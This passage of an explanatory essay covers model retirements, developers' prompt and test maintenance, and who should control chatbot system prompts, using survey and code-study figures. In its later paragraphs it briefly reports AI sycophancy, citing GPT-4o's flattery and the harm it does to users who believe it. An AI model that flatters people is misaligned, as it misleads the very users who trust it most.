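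Many developers don't test at all. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code for changes that moved away from a model OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was shutting down. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model would normally fail. In one app that identified dog breeds, the error went unnoticed because the software answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

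Only 8% of the developers' notes on their changes mentioned editing a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned a set of tests. Such notes are often brief, so the true shares may be higher, but most developers seem to have changed the model name and hoped the old prompts would work. Longer notice was associated with earlier action. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of changes came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice. Its closure required developers to rewrite their code, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

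When a model is retired, chatbot products automatically move users to its successor. This saves users work, but they also get no error message to prompt them to check whether their custom instructions still have the same effect.

### Who should do this work?

In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 79% of the 109 participants wanted some influence over system prompts. Few wanted to write the whole prompt themselves:

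| Preferred form of influence | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Setting their own preferences | 20% |
| Choosing from ready-made options | 15% |
| Letting the prompt adapt automatically | 14% |
| Editing without restrictions | 8% |
| No influence | 13% |

People who say in a survey that they want control may not use it, especially if it takes effort. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier research that found most users never change a system's default settings, but they give no figure, and the research wasn't specifically about chatbots.

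Shanto and colleagues looked for instruction files in 1,000 software projects where coding agents had already proposed changes. They found at least one in 66.2% of the more popular projects and 50.2% of the less popular ones. So about four in ten projects had none, even though programmers are used to configuring their tools. The share of ordinary chatbot users who never write instructions is probably higher, though the comparison is rough.

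The best argument for user control is that people want different things. No default length suits both the gardener's newsletter and a lawyer's contract, and only the gardener knows when their preferences have changed. Some survey participants also distrusted companies' choices. One feared that a system prompt could reflect "the company's agenda" or a developer's hidden biases. xAI's attempts to shift Grok's political answers make this worry plausible.

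On the other hand, good defaults help people who never open the settings. A company can also do work that an individual can't, such as comparing two wordings on hundreds of replies or rerunning the tests after each update. Leaving this work to users would be particularly unfair with sycophancy, because someone who enjoys flattery and believes it has little reason to write an instruction against it, and may be the person it harms most. Neumann and colleagues warn that companies could use customisation to shift responsibility onto users when something goes wrong.

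Relying on defaults is risky because a bad one affects everyone at once, as GPT-4o's flattery did. But this is mainly a reason for companies to test their defaults more carefully, since users who never change their settings will get the default anyway.

Companies should probably handle errors, by making their models accurate and willing to disagree without being asked, and let users set preferences such as length, tone and format. Companies could also do much of the work of maintaining users' choices. For example, before moving the gardener to a new model, OpenAI could ask permission to rerun a few of the gardener's old newsletter requests, then list the custom instructions the new model no longer follows.
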